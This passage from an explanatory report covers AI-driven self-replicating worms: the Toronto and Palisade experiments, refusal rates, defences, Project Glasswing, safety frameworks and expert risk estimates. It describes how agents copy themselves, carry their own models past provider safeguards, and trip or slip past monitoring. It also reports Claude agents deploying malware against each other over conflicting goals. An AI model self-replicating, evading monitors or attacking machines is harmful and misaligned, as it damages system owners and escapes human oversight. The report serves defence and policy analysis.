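This limit is easing because newer models can do more at the same size, as Palisade found with its two 35-billion-parameter models. An attacker could therefore send a more capable model in the same amount of time. A worm can also avoid most transfers if weak machines send their requests to a model already running elsewhere, as in the Toronto design.

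### How fast the Toronto worm grew

The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in seven days, doubling every 1.6 days on average. The Morris worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours. Even if that had taken a full day, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every two hours. The Toronto worm would take about 20 days to reach 6,000 machines at its average rate.

The doubling time is only an average because the growth was not exponential. Guan and colleagues found that the number of copies rose roughly linearly at first, then levelled off as the easier targets ran out. If every copy had worked at full speed, growth should have accelerated early on. One likely reason it did not is that the copies shared a pool of graphics processors, so each new copy added work without adding inference capacity.

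Each copy of the worm made less than one attempt per day on average. A 100-megabit connection could transfer a 54-gigabyte model 20 times a day, so inference would have limited the worm much more than bandwidth, even if it had copied its model at every hop.

The same results give a rough deadline for defenders. If the number of copies rose steadily from one to 21, an average of about 11 were running, and each produced a new copy about every four days. Removing copies in less than four days on average would have kept *R* below one over the whole run. The deadline would have been shorter at the start, when there were more easy targets and fewer copies competing for them.

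Companies often take longer than that to detect an intrusion. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days, by which time a worm doubling every 1.6 days would have about 80 copies. A worm that scans constantly might be noticed sooner than a typical intruder, but even one that spreads slowly by the standards of 1988 can make many copies of itself before an ordinary security team detects it.

Faster inference and models that need fewer steps per target would both shorten the doubling time, and Guan and colleagues expect both to leave defenders less time. Inference speed limits the spread much more on cheap household devices. The 15 TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested would together need an estimated four days or more per target, so they could make fewer than two attempts a week.

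### The supply of suitable hardware

If detection takes ten days and 19% of attempts succeed, a worm needs only about one attempt every two days to keep *R* above one. If 6% succeed, it needs about five attempts every three days. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, so they would have had time for many more attempts than either rate requires.

The calculation assumes that the worm never runs out of easy targets with a suitable graphics processor. Such servers are scarce, so Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle.

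Weak machines can partly compensate for the shortage of suitable servers. Suppose an infected server takes over 0.4 other servers and three cameras on average, and each camera lets the worm infect 0.3 more servers. A worm that used only servers would die out, because *R* would be 0.4. With the cameras, each server leads to 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3 new ones, so the outbreak grows. If other devices on the same network can reach the suitable servers, a count of those servers alone therefore underestimates how far a worm could spread.

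Cameras and printers add no capacity to run the worm's model. Five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network were supposed to have a graphics processor. If the worm broke into 70% of those and installed its model on 69% of the ones it entered, its average rates in the two parts of the experiment, it would have had two or three model servers of its own for about 20 copies. Retries could raise that number, but each additional copy would still wait longer for its turn on a server.

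The graphics processor may also be in use already. A server running its owner's model has little memory left for a second one, so the worm would have to wait for a quiet period or interrupt the owner's work, and the owner would probably notice an interruption. Neither experiment tested installation on a busy machine.

The hardware limit is easing as capable models shrink. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B both completed Palisade's test in 2026. Both are small enough for the best home graphics cards, according to a size limit that Air and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI. Palisade ran them on data-centre processors, so their speed and reliability on a gaming computer are unknown. If they work there, the malware would have many more potential targets.

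### Visible computing load and traffic

A worm that carries its own model does things that a security team can see. It scans for other machines, moves a very large file, starts a program that serves a model, and keeps a graphics processor busy for hours. The Toronto worm also added its own login keys to machines, contacted its other copies through unusual network ports, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues suggest monitoring for these patterns but warn that a different worm might not share them.

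Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thought, like other outside experts, that even medium monitoring might make the test results look far less frightening, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

How well this limit works depends on what is normal for the machine. A large model transfer stands out less at a company that works with AI than in an ordinary office. A printer is easier still to judge, because it has no ordinary reason to exchange hundreds of long messages with another machine every time it contacts a new address. Air and colleagues also found that their agents transferred files in several ways and set up each machine a little differently, so a rule matching one exact sequence would have missed some copies.

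Monitoring affects *R* only if somebody acts on the alert. In the example with ten attempts per hop, an alarm ended the attack at once. If a security team instead took three days to investigate, a worm growing as fast as the Toronto one would nearly quadruple in that time.

Better models ease this limit only indirectly. Smaller files mean shorter transfers, and more efficient models need less computing for each target. As more companies run their own models, such transfers and computing will also become more common on legitimate servers. But a better model still has to find machines, log in to them and run somewhere. Without a test on a monitored network, the number of days before removal remains the least certain part of the calculation.

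### Model errors

Small improvements in reliability can greatly increase a worm's chance of success because each attempt has many steps. A model that passes each of Palisade's eight milestones 81% of the time will complete them all in about 19% of attempts, which is the rate for Qwen3.5-122B. At 97% per milestone, the overall rate rises to about 80%, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

The effect is even larger over several hops. If Qwen3.6-27B kept its first-hop success rate of 33% at later hops, ten attempts at each hop would give it about a 95% chance of completing three hops, compared with 25% for Qwen3.5-122B. This assumption is optimistic because the larger model did worse at later hops.

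Air and colleagues report that when a run failed after the break-in, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent reached the limit on how much text its model can take in. These failures are weak evidence about whether the model understood the task, so the success rate could rise even without better hacking skills.

This limit is weakening quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. An attack on one machine is short by comparison, although a defended network can present difficulties that a software task does not.

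Criminals have been slower to benefit. In June 2026 a security researcher told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks were not very good, because attackers were not yet skilled enough at using models to do what they wanted. Their lack of skill could suddenly stop limiting attacks if one skilled group shared or sold a harness as good as the Toronto worm's.

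### Refusals

Refusals lower the success rate even when the attacker makes no technical mistake. If refusals count as failures, the success rates for Qwen3.5-122B fall to 7%, 9% and 1.4% over the three hops. Its chance of completing all three with one attempt at each drops from about one in 1,000 to one in 11,000. With ten attempts at each hop, it drops from 25% to about 4%.

| Model in Palisade's test | Runs refused |
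|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 42 of 127 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 46 of 82 (56%) |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 77 of 124 (62%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 of 26 (4%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 31 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 (19%) |

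OpenAI's models refused more often with each release, and the later Claude models refused more often than Opus 4. The open-weight models showed no such trend. Qwen3.5-122B had one of the highest refusal rates at the first hop, but it refused in none of 114 runs at the second hop and in 78% of 421 runs at the third. The instructions and targets varied, so the rates are not a clean comparison of the models, but they show that a model's refusal in one situation is a poor guide to what it will do in another.

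As AI improves, some hosted models are getting better at refusing malicious requests, but attackers can also do without those models more easily. In June 2026 Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who had been buying stolen account keys or specially made malicious models could now build their own tools with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Refusals can at most delay a worm that carries its own model, because no provider sees them.

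### When copies stop working together

Each copy of the Toronto worm reserved a target before attacking it, so that two copies did not work on the same machine. Each new copy received a list of the remaining targets, and when one copy found a password, the others could use it.

If the copies lost contact with each other, they would waste some attempts on machines that were already infected. With 20 of 33 machines infected, a copy that chose a target at random would pick an infected one about 60% of the time. The Toronto worm could recognise and skip many infected machines, so it would waste fewer attempts than this. Losing shared passwords could slow the worm more, since a copy with a valid password doesn't have to break in.

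Copies can also lose what earlier copies learned. If a copy in Anthropic's study of household devices had started without earlier copies' notes, its success rate at setting up a model might have fallen from 84% back towards 45%. Such a drop would nearly halve a worm's *R*.

The copies could fail more seriously if their goals diverge. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 with three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers asked them to rewrite shared code in another programming language but gave them conflicting goals, and the agents used self-replicating malware against each other. Being the same model is evidently not enough to make copies cooperate.

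A worm's copies would normally start with the same goal, so they would be less likely to attack each other. Palisade's agents passed on the original instructions at every hop. Conflict becomes more likely if copies rewrite their own instructions, or if two attackers release worms on the same network. Even then, every infected machine would have an intruder on it, and the conflict may damage the owner's files.

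It is unclear whether more capable models make coordination easier for worms. They should be better at keeping and using shared notes, but the Claude experiment shows that they can also do more harm to each other when their instructions conflict. Either way, if each copy of a worm has its own model, losing contact with the other copies would slow the worm but not stop it.

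## What defenders, model providers and governments can do

Each countermeasure blocks only some of the routes that AI-driven malware can take. For example, a provider can cut off an implanted agent by closing the attacker's account that the agent depends on, but this does not affect a worm that runs its own model. Several measures have worked in experiments or real incidents. Nobody has tested the main defences against a worm that runs its own model, because the Toronto and Palisade networks had no active defences.

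| Route | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text that spreads between agents | Run each agent's tools in a container that discards changes | AgentWorm's success rate fell to zero |
| Malware that gives orders to the victim's agent | Keep the agent inside one folder | Almost a quarter of Gemini runs in the Nx attack failed for this reason |
| Poisoned packages | Stop installation scripts from running by default | Closed the main route of Shai-Hulud 2.0, but a new version used another within a month |
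| Malware that relies on a hosted model | Close the account | Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX |
| A worm that carries its own model | Divide the network and isolate infected machines quickly | Not tested |

### Why one patch is not enough

A worm steered by a model can look for another way in after a patch closes the first. Suppose a server has three weaknesses, and the worm has a 40% chance of exploiting each one. Its chance of getting in is 78%. Fixing one weakness lowers this to 64%, fixing two lowers it to 40%, and fixing all three lowers it to zero. Because the last fix lowers the chance most, a team with time for only three fixes will reduce its risk more by fixing every weakness on one important server than by fixing one weakness on each of three servers.

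Securing many machines also protects the ones that stay vulnerable, because the worm runs out of targets. The outbreak dies out once the share of secure machines exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of others each infected machine would infect if every machine were vulnerable. That threshold is half when *R* is two and three-quarters when *R* is four. The same formula gives the share of people who need immunity to stop a disease. The formula assumes that the worm spends as much time on secure machines as on vulnerable ones. A worm that skipped the secure ones would be harder to stop.

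Vendors' patches close only some weaknesses. Eleven of the weaknesses in the Toronto network came from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and one was the flaw that WannaCry used in 2017. Updates for these have long existed. Other machines had default passwords, missing access checks or overly broad permissions, and their owners would have to find and fix these mistakes themselves.

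Guan and colleagues recommend comparing how fast a worm spreads with how long a patch takes to test and install. Their worm needed about five days to reach half the network, so a company that installs updates once a month would usually be too late. They suggest using automated tools to confirm that a reported flaw is real, check that a patch works and forecast when it will be ready.

### Limiting spread inside a network

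Defenders can divide a network into segments and allow only the connections that people and programs need for their work. If a company's 300 machines can all reach one another, an infected machine can attack the other 299. With ten segments of 30, it can attack only 29, unless the worm takes over a machine that is allowed to connect to other segments. Every allowed connection between segments is a possible path for the worm, so the company has to keep removing those it no longer needs.

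Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero trust", in which every access request needs proof of identity and permission, even if it comes from inside the network. They also propose removing unneeded software from each machine, because every extra program may contain a flaw.

The most useful barrier against a worm with its own model may be around the servers with graphics processors. In the previous chapter's example, infected cameras raised the number of new infected servers per infected server from 0.4 to 1.3. A rule that stopped cameras from contacting those servers would bring that number back to 0.4 and end the outbreak. A worm on a camera would also have no model to use, unless the camera could reach one elsewhere. Many companies have only a few such servers, so the rule should be fairly easy to maintain.

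Replacing reused passwords with unique ones works against all kinds of worm. Several machines in the Toronto network shared passwords, and unique passwords with a second login factor would have blocked that route. Programs that log in to other machines usually cannot use a second factor, so administrators should limit each program's account to the machines it needs.

A security team can detect a worm that installs its own model by keeping a list of machines that are supposed to run models and investigating when a model starts on any other machine. Except at companies that develop AI, an unexpected model or a very large transfer should be rare enough on an ordinary office server to justify disconnecting the server automatically.

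Air and colleagues warn that new copies could appear faster than people can find and remove them, so automatic disconnection could be important. With malware like the Tensorlake version of Shai-Hulud, which punished victims for cancelling a stolen token, it may also be safer for responders to shut down an infected machine before cancelling its credentials.

### Limiting what agents can do

A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow. Cline's agent read reports from strangers, could run commands and had a path to the system that published new releases. Removing any one of these would have made it much less dangerous.

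Developers can separate untrusted text from powerful tools by using two agents. The first reads reports from strangers but can only choose a label from a fixed list, such as "bug", "question" or "spam". The second can change files but sees only the label. An injected instruction can then cause a wrong label but cannot reach the agent that has the tools. The protection is much weaker if the first agent writes a free-form summary, because the summary may repeat the instruction.

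The harness should enforce such limits, because a model may ignore a written rule, as some agents did in the AgentWorm tests. If the harness let only the owner edit an agent's startup files, the protection would not depend on the model's judgement.

Owners pay more attention to approval requests if they receive few of them. An agent could read files and draft messages freely but have to ask before it sends money, contacts someone new, installs an add-on or publishes software. The harness should display the exact action, including the amount and the recipient's account for a payment, because a hijacked agent could describe a harmful payment as routine.

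Waiting a few days before installing new versions of packages and add-ons is an easy protection. The malicious versions of Nx, Cline and the Trivy extension were each available for less than two days, so a three-day wait would have avoided them all. Waiting can help even if most customers do it, because security companies scan new packages automatically. But it also delays security fixes, so urgent patches need an exception.

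Provenance records and marketplace scanners also help, but malicious releases have gotten past each. A company can rely less on these checks by keeping publishing tokens and payment details off the machines where developers try new software.

### What model providers can block

Providers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, block requests before the model answers, and close accounts. Anthropic (2026) has published a plan with four layers, which it wrote in 2024 mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in mind:

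- Access rules give different users different safeguards.
- Classifiers check requests and answers as they pass through.
- Slower monitoring uses a cheap model to scan conversations and sends suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- A response team updates the safeguards when someone finds a way around them.

The third layer could be important against malware such as PromptLock, whose separate requests look more suspicious together than one at a time.

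Safeguards that block direct requests can work well. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. For security professionals authorized to carry out test attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

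So the safeguards, rather than a lack of ability in the model, stopped ordinary users. This makes the vetted accounts worth stealing, and providers have to protect them accordingly. The result does not show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking parts, as the Chinese espionage group did.

None of this affects a worm with its own model, so Guan and colleagues consider even perfect provider controls irrelevant to stopping one.

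### Finding and fixing flaws first

The abilities that let a worm find weaknesses can also help defenders. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to search an organisation's own network for weaknesses and fix them, but they have not tested this. The largest similar effort in practice is Project Glasswing, in which companies use Anthropic's models to look for flaws in important software.

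Anthropic started the project on 7 April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, and promised up to $100 million in free use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One of the first discoveries was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

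Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. By October, Anthropic put the partners' total from April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws. It expected the true number to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. That estimate is uncertain because the partners who did not answer may have found fewer.

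Finding flaws has proved much easier than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for its separate search of open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
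| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about 12%. If they made all of those patches after the project began in April, they fixed about 90 a month. At that rate, patching the rest would take about four years. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

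### How much Project Glasswing has helped

The security company VulnCheck is the project's most detailed critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixed flaws, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that figure. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, whereas the 629 comes from Anthropic's summary of the same project. The list is probably incomplete, because VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws.

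VulnCheck also questions how many of the findings are useful. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They rejected 19 and judged the other six to be of low severity. Outside companies confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside review, so some maintainers may see a far higher share of false alarms than the outside companies did.

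Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if developers had fixed the flaws before criminals learned about them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its results without seeing the details. For open-source software, Anthropic has partly addressed this by publishing a coded fingerprint of each listed finding, which outsiders can later compare with the full description. Outsiders have no similar way to check the 129,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

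The project probably does less to stop worms like the Toronto one than a reader might expect from the totals. That worm used known flaws and configuration mistakes, while Glasswing mainly looks for flaws that nobody knew about. Publishing a patch can also help attackers for a time, because it reveals the flaw before everyone has installed the update. The Toronto worm could exploit newly published flaws, so finding more flaws makes it more important to install updates quickly. The Hacker News cites work by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so those patches need checking too.

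Even so, the 271 Firefox fixes probably protect many people. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed, where most of the delay occurs.

### Who gets early access

Defenders get a head start if they receive a strong model before attackers do, but someone has to choose which defenders receive it. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein pointed out that Glasswing would at first reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable systems. He expected the United States to protect its own interests first and other countries to struggle. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but that won't fix an old scanner or a reused password, which may be the hospital's main weakness.

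Anthropic has since widened access. In August it began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Customers receive the results but cannot give the model other tasks, which makes misuse harder. In October it introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. The lowest, for purely defensive work such as analysing malware, still blocked 46 of the 50 cyber tasks, while the next, which permits authorised test attacks, blocked none. This division may be sensible, but the lowest level could be too restrictive for defenders who need to check whether a flaw is exploitable.

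### Self-replication in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, included autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" in October 2024, which did not by itself require the stronger safeguards, and removed it from the thresholds in February 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked abilities to a research category in 2025, so the ability no longer delays a model's release.

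Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for AI that automates research. It has no separate threshold for self-replication or cyberattack. A model that spreads by itself could fall under the threshold for misaligned AI, but that threshold covers sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely, so a worm could cause billions of dollars in damage without meeting it.

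Anthropic does not explain in its version history why it dropped self-replication. Its broader reason for rewriting the policy in 2026 is that if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the threshold. Copying a model to a new server is mostly ordinary engineering, so a company that held back every model able to do it would hold back many useful ones. The harm depends more on whether the model can break in and whether it would try.

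The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic removed the threshold in the same month it released Opus 4.6, which did far better than earlier Claude models in Palisade's test. Without a threshold, a result like this does not oblige the company to take any specific action. Anthropic does promise regular reports on the overall risk of its models, but reporting leaves it more freedom than a rule set in advance.

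The change to the threshold matters less for malware than for the risk that a company's own model escapes. A worm directed by Opus would still have to carry another company's model, and neither framework applies to Alibaba or Z.ai, whose open-weight models completed the Palisade and household-device tests.

### The dispute over releasing weights

A developer can keep a model out of most attackers' hands by not publishing its weights. This is the main argument against releasing the most capable models, and the Toronto and Palisade results support it.

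Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or bank can use one to search private code without sending it to another company, and no provider can block its work by mistake. Researchers need these models too, since both experiments relied on them. Withholding future models would not stop attackers from continuing to use existing ones, such as the 2025 model used by the Toronto worm.

Goldstein expects attempts to contain advanced AI to fail, because models leak and rivals usually catch up within months. His example of a leak involved 512,000 lines of Anthropic's code, not a model's weights, so it is weak evidence that models leak. His point about rivals is stronger, but a six-month delay still helps if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Glasswing's low patching rate suggests that open-source projects would need more help to do so.

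Both sides need reliable tests of what a model can do before its release, and Guan and colleagues think the usual ones are too easy to pass. Evaluators have often given models a simple harness or assumed that further training was the main way to make them more dangerous. With a better harness, the Toronto team built a dangerous worm using a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. A developer that relied on a weaker test could publish a model's weights and discover the danger only after it could no longer withdraw them. Testing with the best available harness would reduce this risk, though attackers may later build a better one.

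### What governments can add

Governments can help with problems that no single company has enough reason to solve, such as the shortage of people to fix open-source software. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the start of Glasswing and later promised $35 million in credits for its models. Credits can help find flaws and draft patches, but maintainers still have to check each patch, so spending public money on their time could do more than paying for another search for flaws.

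Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Goldstein that operators of power plants and water systems often leave old equipment without updates for years because a change could cause failures elsewhere. Faster patching will not help much there. Regulators could instead require operators to separate this equipment from office networks, and require makers of household devices to sell them without shared passwords or open control ports.

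Governments could also set rules for research on AI-driven malware. Guan and colleagues want independent experts to review how each experiment will contain its agents, and they want minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. They had to work out new procedures with their university because none existed for this kind of research. In July, test agents run by AISI, a government institute, acted against real people, which suggests that public bodies should have to meet the same standards.

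## What has happened so far and how much harm experts expect

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of malware spreading in the real world while running on a model it carried. The closest examples were the Palisade and Toronto worms, which researchers released on their own machines.

This is fairly good evidence that such malware was not widespread. A model of many gigabytes would be hard to miss when examining an infected machine, and a worm that makes hundreds of requests to a model for each target leaves plenty of traces. The evidence against a small outbreak is weaker, because many victims wipe a machine without examining it, and an organisation that found such a worm might not announce it.

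In 2026, agencies did report a change in how human attackers work. By the autumn, many were directing AI agents to do much of the hacking.

### Attacks by people using agents

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Isolated cases had occurred earlier in the year, such as an intrusion in May that the security company Sysdig attributed to an AI agent.

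Many of the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses originally built to test an organisation's defences with its permission. A person gives the framework a goal, and it plans the attack, carries out each step and uses the result to choose the next one (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). It can attack many targets at once. Attackers combine the framework with a cheap open-weight model or with illegally resold access to a hosted model.

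ARTEX, an open-source program released in July, is the framework that agencies mention most. Attackers adopted it within weeks. Its developer removed it from GitHub in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. A count up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers and security testers run some of these panels, so the figure doesn't measure the number of attackers. But the number that appeared after the removal suggests that removing an open-source attack tool achieves little once people have copies, which is also the problem with a model's weights.

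| Targets | Attacker | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Attackers seeking money | Theft of personal information on about 67,000 people |
| Customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted logins to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems, some of which the group entered |
| More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Vapor Panda, a group based in China | Malware planted at nine of them |

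The South Korean figure comes from a November FBI alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Microsoft described the ConnectWise attacks, and CrowdStrike described the Vapor Panda campaign. In several of the ConnectWise attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, so a security team that reviewed its alerts once a day would have been too late.

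On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. Attackers had used them since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not a superhuman system. A presidential order directs the agency to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

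Nobody has published how many of these attacks succeeded. The FBI gave no count and named no victims. By November, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not separate attempts from break-ins.

None of the campaigns in the table was a worm. People chose the targets and supervised the agents, and the published accounts do not describe a framework copying itself onto victims' machines. The campaigns are still relevant to AI-driven malware because the agents did much of what a worm has to do each time it spreads to a new machine, and they did it against real organisations rather than undefended test networks.

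### Why the NCSC thinks good practice would stop most of them

According to the NCSC, these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. CISA similarly concluded that the frameworks use the same techniques against the same flaws, only faster and against more organisations.

The agents' advantage is that they search thoroughly, cheaply and tirelessly. The NCSC warned that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI adds that agents quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain full control of a system. A company that fixes its most severe flaws first could leave all of those mistakes in place, so the FBI recommends starting with flaws that lie on a path to important systems.

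The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks the agency saw. Today's frameworks produce a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect, but the agency expects that later ones may produce less. Good practice is also difficult, because an attacker needs only one forgotten key that a large organisation has failed to find. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

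A week later, the NCSC sounded more worried. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by AISI, the UK government body that tests leading models, and the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. This is consistent with the NCSC's November warning, which described what attackers were already doing. The test measured what the best models can do, and most attackers may not have such models yet.

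The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Infrastructure operators in the United States were already dealing with such incidents by November, so two years may be a cautious estimate.

### How GovAI models the risk

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is one of the few public attempts to quantify the possible harm. The paper covers worms that a person uses AI to develop but that then follow fixed code, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It leaves out worms that can change their own code after release (as the Toronto worm could), worms that only build botnets, and any harm to health or international relations.

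Their model has three parts: how many attackers could build a destructive worm, how willing those attackers are to release one, and how much damage it would do.

On capability, Halstead and Righetti argue that one task is much harder than the rest, often by a factor of ten or more. The attacker needs what they call an elite exploit, which has four properties:

- It works without any action by the victim, so the worm does not have to wait for someone to click.
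- It lets the attacker run any code on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's rights, which are enough to lock or erase almost everything.
- It works against software on more than 10 million systems, so the worm does not soon run out of targets.

Their main evidence is what happened in 2017. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits of this kind, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April. WannaCry used the leaked exploits in May, and NotPetya used them in June. Developing the exploits was the hardest part, and once they were public, the people behind the two worms needed only weeks to do the rest.

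Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would release worms again if AI made it easy enough. Their evidence comes from 1998 to 2005, when software was much easier to attack and individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security has since improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

GovAI's survey estimated the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, compared with perhaps 15 to 55 states with serious hacking programmes. If AI enabled a quarter of those individuals to build an elite exploit, 2,500 to 25,000 more people could do so. Nobody knows what share of them would release a worm. If one in 10,000 did so each year, to take an illustrative figure, there would on average be a new worm every four years at the low end and two or three a year at the high end.

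Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. They found many published estimates of worm damage unreliable, so these figures are rough. With modest changes to the code, each attack might have caused around $100 billion in damage. A kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's developers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, although it caused severe harm elsewhere.

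There is no agreed level at which such damage counts as catastrophic. California's law on leading AI developers, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks AI abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. Another attack as damaging as NotPetya, at about $10 billion, would fall between the two.

### What the survey found

GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people answering in each wave. Respondents compared a situation in which AI stopped improving with one in which an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months. In the second situation, anyone could download the model, and it had no safeguards.

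| Measure | Change if AI reached that level |
|---|---|
| Expected damage from the first major worm in a year | Roughly $1 billion to $10 billion higher |
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 | About three times as high |
| Expected damage from all such worms in a year | Two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |

The first row comes from GovAI's three-part model, and the other two come from asking people directly about the overall risk. Halstead and Righetti summarise the direct estimates as a three- to fivefold rise in risk.

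Expected damage is an average over everything that might happen, including years with no worm. A 1% chance each year of a $100 billion attack adds $1 billion to expected annual damage. The respondents therefore did not necessarily think a typical year would bring tens of billions in losses.

The experts seem to have given considerable weight to rare disasters. If the annual damage they expected rose at most fivefold and reached at least $10 billion, they must have expected at least $2 billion a year without any improvement in AI. By comparison, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $1.1 billion a year when averaged over 2017 to 2026.

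I would not lean heavily on these numbers.

The group was small, and everyone in it had read a draft of GovAI's report before answering, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. They also disagreed widely about how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Safeguards, and forecasts that events may have overtaken

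The survey also asked about two ways to reduce the risk. A developer could keep the model on its own servers with safeguards against misuse, or it could give vetted defenders a four-month head start before publishing the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either measure would lower the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed about how much.

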